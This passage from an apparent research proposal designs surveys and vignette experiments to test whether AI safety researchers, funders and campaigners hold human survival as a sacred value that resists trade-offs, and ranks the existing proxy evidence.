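where 0.3 is the average of the two shares. The answer is just over 81, so the team needs 82 people per group, or 492 in all. Telling 40% from 30% would take about 356 per group. The team should also choose one main comparison in advance, such as safety researchers against developers. If it compared every committed group with every other group, and used a stricter significance level to allow for nine tests, it would need about 136 people in each.

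Finding 82 safety researchers looks feasible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and another 500 in non-technical work. AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and promising to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. At that rate, 492 responses would cost just under $20,000.

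Funders are scarcer. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), about 30 people at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, work on AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy has about 13 staff working on AI safety, and Macroscopic has about eight staff in total. The team could add private donors and the part-time recommenders who advise another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or it could try to survey nearly every professional grant-maker. If there were 50 of them, 40 answered, and 16 of those refused every trade, then between 32% and 52% of all 50 would refuse, whatever the other ten thought. The group is so small that colleagues could identify a respondent from a job title, so the team shouldn't publish individual answers.

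Campaigners are easier to find, but not all of them are worried about extinction. PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, describes itself as a coalition of people who want a pause for any reason, including artists who object to copyright abuse. The team should ask campaigners for their main reason and separately analyse those who name extinction.

### Refusing a trade

Baron and Spranca's three-option question about fish species, which Bartels and Medin reprint, is easy to adapt. Respondents would read that a company wants to run an AI experiment that would add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. They would then say whether they have no objection, would accept the experiment for a great enough benefit, or would never accept it.

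Anyone who chose "never" would then try to think of a benefit that would justify the experiment. They could also say that it was unacceptable as a general rule, but with exceptions "if we are sure enough". Baron and Leshner's respondents chose that answer in 28% of cases. Without that option, people with firm but flexible rules could look like absolutists.

Bartels and Medin also asked about unrelated issues, such as jailing people for nonviolent political views. The team should do the same, because someone who answers "never" to everything may not feel anything special about extinction.

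Respondents would then consider specific offers, in random order, and rate how angry each one made them. The table gives the answers to expect from four kinds of people, assuming that the money, the cure and the famine relief have no lasting effect on the distant future.

| Offered in return for 0.01 points of extinction risk | Finite value, counting people now alive | Finite value, counting future generations | Survival always comes first | Nobody may add any risk |
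|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in company profit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $20 trillion, shared among everyone alive | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A cure for every cancer | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| An end to a famine that would kill 50 million people | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| All human life 5% better from now on, if humanity survives | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
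| A cut of 0.02 points in the extinction risk from pandemics | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

Most surveys would stop at the offer of a cure for cancer. Three of the four kinds of people give the same answer to that offer, but their answers to the last two offers distinguish them.

The team should also reverse the trade by asking respondents who won't accept 0.01 points of extra risk for a cancer cure whether they would give up the cure to remove 0.01 points of existing risk. Someone who always put survival first would give it up. A respondent who would rather keep the cure is probably following a rule against adding risk, or weighing losses more heavily than gains, and does not treat survival as infinitely valuable.

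Respondents lose nothing by refusing an imaginary trade. To raise the stakes slightly, the team could offer them $100 to sign a statement that they would accept a higher risk of human extinction in exchange for money. Some people would refuse only because the statement was false, so the team should also offer respondents $100 to sign a false statement about something trivial, such as their favourite food.

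### Paying for larger and smaller reductions

To test sensitivity to quantity, the team could ask respondents for the most that the world's governments should pay to cut extinction risk by 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. A small fund would be a worse payer to name, because its budget would limit the answers. The team should also tell respondents to assume that no cheaper project exists. Otherwise respondents may give the going rate for safety work, as many of the people who answered Zhang did, instead of what the reduction is worth to them.

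For each person, the team would then fit the line

ln(payment) = a + b ln(reduction)

The slope, b, measures how strongly the payment depends on the size of the reduction. Someone with a fixed price per basis point would pay ten times as much for ten times the reduction, which gives a slope of 1.

| Respondent | 0.001 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | Slope (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | 1 |
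| Ben | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
| Carla | Refuses to answer | Refuses to answer | Refuses to answer | None |

Most people would probably fall between Anna and Ben. Someone who doubled the payment each time the reduction grew tenfold would have a slope of about 0.3.

The slope can mislead because, with three evenly spaced points, it depends only on the first and last answers. A person who answered $10 million, $10 million and $1 billion would also have a slope of 1, even though they ignored the difference between the two smaller reductions. The team should also look at the change from each answer to the next.

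Ben may hold survival sacred, or he may neglect scale as most people do. To find out which, the team could ask him the same questions about a hazard that nobody holds sacred, such as a solar storm that knocks out every television satellite. If his slope is zero for that too, his zero slope for extinction isn't evidence that he holds survival sacred. A person who would pay everything the world has for any reduction in the risk would also have a slope of zero, but the payments would be enormous.

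Carla has no slope, but leaving her out would remove the kind of person the study is looking for. The team should report how many people refuse and ask them why. It could also reverse the question and ask them how small an added risk would have to be before they would accept it for a cure for cancer. If Carla says she would accept only zero, her answer is more informative than a blank.

Small probabilities are hard to grasp, which is also a problem in research on health risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Valuation of Risks to Human Health Insensitivity to Magnitude?* describes a Harvard project, funded by the agency, whose researchers planned to test aids such as comparing a probability to minutes in a year. On that scale, 0.001% is about five minutes and 0.1% is nearly nine hours. They also planned to show different reductions to different people. The team should do this with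 the first question, since respondents who see all three reductions together may scale their answers just to look consistent.

A second test of quantity could use both of the question formats that gave Bartels and Medin opposite results. Participants would consider a safety programme that removes a 1% risk of extinction but creates a smaller risk of its own. Half of each group would name the largest new risk they would accept. The other half would say yes or no to the programme at new risks of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.9%.

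Researchers could add a new risk of 1.1%, which makes the programme worse than doing nothing, to identify people who say yes to everything without looking at the numbers. If committed people seem insensitive to quantity in only one format, the format is a more likely explanation than a sacred value.

### The grant-maker's decision

To test for outrage, the team could adapt the hospital story that Tetlock and colleagues used. In the new story, Ruth runs a family foundation with $30 million left to give. In the taboo version, she must choose between a project that would cut extinction risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points and a concert hall. In the tragic version, she must choose between the AI project and one that would cut extinction risk from pandemics by the same amount. She decides either quickly or after weeks of thought, and funds either the AI project or the alternative. Each respondent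 would read one of the eight resulting stories.

Respondents would rate how wrong, disgusting and upsetting Ruth's decision was, and whether she should lose her job or a friend over it. If she chose the concert hall, almost anyone who cared about extinction might be angry with her. The most telling result would be if committed people were angrier when she chose safety after weeks of thought than when she chose it at once. She would have made the choice they wanted in both cases, so the extra anger would have to come from her weighing the two options or from what that revealed about her.

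The price matters because participants may have disliked Tetlock's hospital manager for hesitating over an obvious bargain. Ruth's project costs $300 million per basis point, about the most that Zhang leaned towards paying for urgent work, so someone who weighs costs and benefits could easily think the decision deserved a few weeks. The slow version should also state that Ruth had already checked the project's estimates and spent the time deciding whether safety was worth more than the concert hall. Otherwise respondents may assume that she was being careful about the evidence.

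The three committed groups, with 82 people each, would provide 246 readers, or about 31 per version. The team could assign half of them to the two versions in which Ruth chooses safety over the concert hall. About 61 people would then read each of those versions, which is enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power, but not to compare researchers, funders and campaigners with one another.

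All respondents should also read the original hospital story. If safety researchers don't object to a manager who agonises over choosing between a child's life and $1 million, their not objecting to Ruth may only mean that they rarely object to such comparisons. If they condemn the manager but not Ruth, they probably don't treat extinction risk as most people treat a child's life.

Tetlock's participants were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about a taboo choice (4.88 on a seven-point scale) than a tragic one (4.06). The team could look for a similar effect by letting respondents divide their $40 donation between AI safety and another cause. However, many committed people might give it all to AI safety whichever story they read.

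### Respondents who recognise the test or doubt the story

Essays popular in AI safety describe the research on sacred values, and some criticise people who refuse to face trade-offs. Respondents who recognise the test may therefore give the calm, calculating answers they think a rational person would give. Showing each person only one version of Ruth's story makes it harder to see what the team is varying. At the end, the team should ask respondents what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently.

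The order of the questions also affects the answers. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people with protected values allowed a harm in 36% of cases when they judged the risky cases first, and in 18% when they stated their values first. The team should randomise the order.

Other respondents won't believe the figures. An experiment that adds exactly 0.01 percentage points of risk sounds absurd to someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Baron and Leshner told people to suppose that the estimates came from the most objective source they could imagine. The team could do the same, then ask what risk respondents actually had in mind. It should report the results with and without people who rejected the premise, since rejecting it may be a way of protecting a sacred value.

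Respondents should also give their own estimates of extinction risk, ideally a week earlier so that the estimates don't influence their other answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, safety researchers' agreement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks averaged 4.71 out of 5, while academics and engineers both averaged below 4. A gap in refusals between safety researchers and developers could therefore come from different forecasts. To check this, the team should compare people from the two groups who gave similar estimates, if there are enough of them. If nearly every safety researcher put the risk above 10% and nearly every developer put it below 1%, no statistical adjustment could separate their values from their forecasts, and the team would have to look for developers who give higher estimates.

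Some people may find the questions so offensive that they close the survey. The invitation shouldn't mention prices, and the team should record which question each person stopped at. If many campaigners quit as soon as they saw the cancer cure, excluding them would hide the strongest reactions.

### Results for and against

The team should publish its predictions before collecting any answers, because nearly any mixture of calm and anger could seem to fit a theory afterwards.

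| Test | Would support a sacred value | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | Committed people refuse the 5% better future much more often than developers with similar risk estimates | Most accept it, or name another benefit that would be enough |
| Quantity | Their slopes are lower for extinction than for satellites, by more than in other groups, and both formats of the safety-programme question show insensitivity | Their slopes are about the same for both hazards |
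| Anger at Ruth | It rises when she thinks for weeks before choosing safety over the concert hall, but not in the tragic version | It stays the same or falls when she takes longer |
| Anger at offers | It rises as the benefit grows | It falls as the benefit grows |

The results about anger should count most, especially if the people who are angry at Ruth for hesitating also refuse the 5% better future. If people refuse without anger, they may put a very high value on survival or distrust anyone who claims to have found a safe exception. If only the company's profit makes them angry, they may just dislike AI companies.

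If the team found no difference between researchers and developers, the groups could still differ. With 82 people in each group, the team could miss a gap of ten percentage points. To conclude that the groups were alike, it would need estimates precise enough to rule out any gap large enough to matter.

### Ranking the evidence already available

Until someone runs such a study, we have to rely on proxies. A good proxy would involve committed people, extinction risk and at least one of the three markers. The table ranks the main proxies by how closely they meet these three criteria.

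| Evidence | Committed people? | Extinction risk? | A marker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in Zhang's discussion | Yes, mostly donors and researchers | Yes, as part of existential risk | Partly, because people were buying safety |
| Replies to Bostrom's paper | Many, but not all | Yes | Outrage, without a controlled comparison |
| Schubert and colleagues' ranking of catastrophes | Yes | Yes | No |
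| Resignations and protests | Yes | Usually | Only indirectly |
| AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers | Yes | Partly | No |
| Law and colleagues' study of effective altruists | Some | No | Partly, through willingness to harm a few to help many |
| Surveys of moral opposition to AI | No | No | Yes, refusal whatever the benefits |
| Laboratory experiments on sacred values | No | No | Yes, all three |

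Zhang's discussion and the replies to Bostrom are tied for first on the list because each provides evidence that the other mostly lacks. Zhang's respondents said what trade-offs they would accept, but they had no reason to be angry. Bostrom's readers did have a reason, though they seldom said what they would accept. The laboratory experiments rank last only as evidence about this community.

AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so anyone can look for further clues. The alignment researchers in the data tended to value liberty more than the effective altruists did. Tetlock's libertarian students hardly minded most taboo deals, so alignment researchers might be slower than other people to take offence when something is given a price. But this inference takes several steps and relies on only 12 students.

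The archives of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum could provide a better proxy, which nobody seems to have tried. The study summarised on Marginal Revolution measured moral language in news headlines, and a team could do something similar with forum comments. The team would collect discussions in which someone openly put a price on extinction risk, and others from the same forums in which someone put a price on a child's life or an animal's suffering. Two readers who didn't know the hypothesis would then mark a sample of the replies for anger, attacks on character and a wish to punish. If a language model's marks matched theirs closely enough, the model could mark the rest.

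The coders should record whether each writer objected to a number, to the person proposing it, or to making the comparison at all. Counting angry words would not be enough, because a writer can call a deal "horrible" and still go on calculating, as one of Bostrom's readers did. The coders should also check how the same writer sounds in ordinary arguments, since some people are rude whatever the topic.

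The archives include offers of very different sizes, from grants of a few million dollars to thousand-year lifespans, so the team could check whether anger rises with the benefit. The team would have to account for who made each offer, because forum members may be harsher towards the founder of an AI company than towards a philosopher they admire. The archives also leave out anyone who was too offended to reply.
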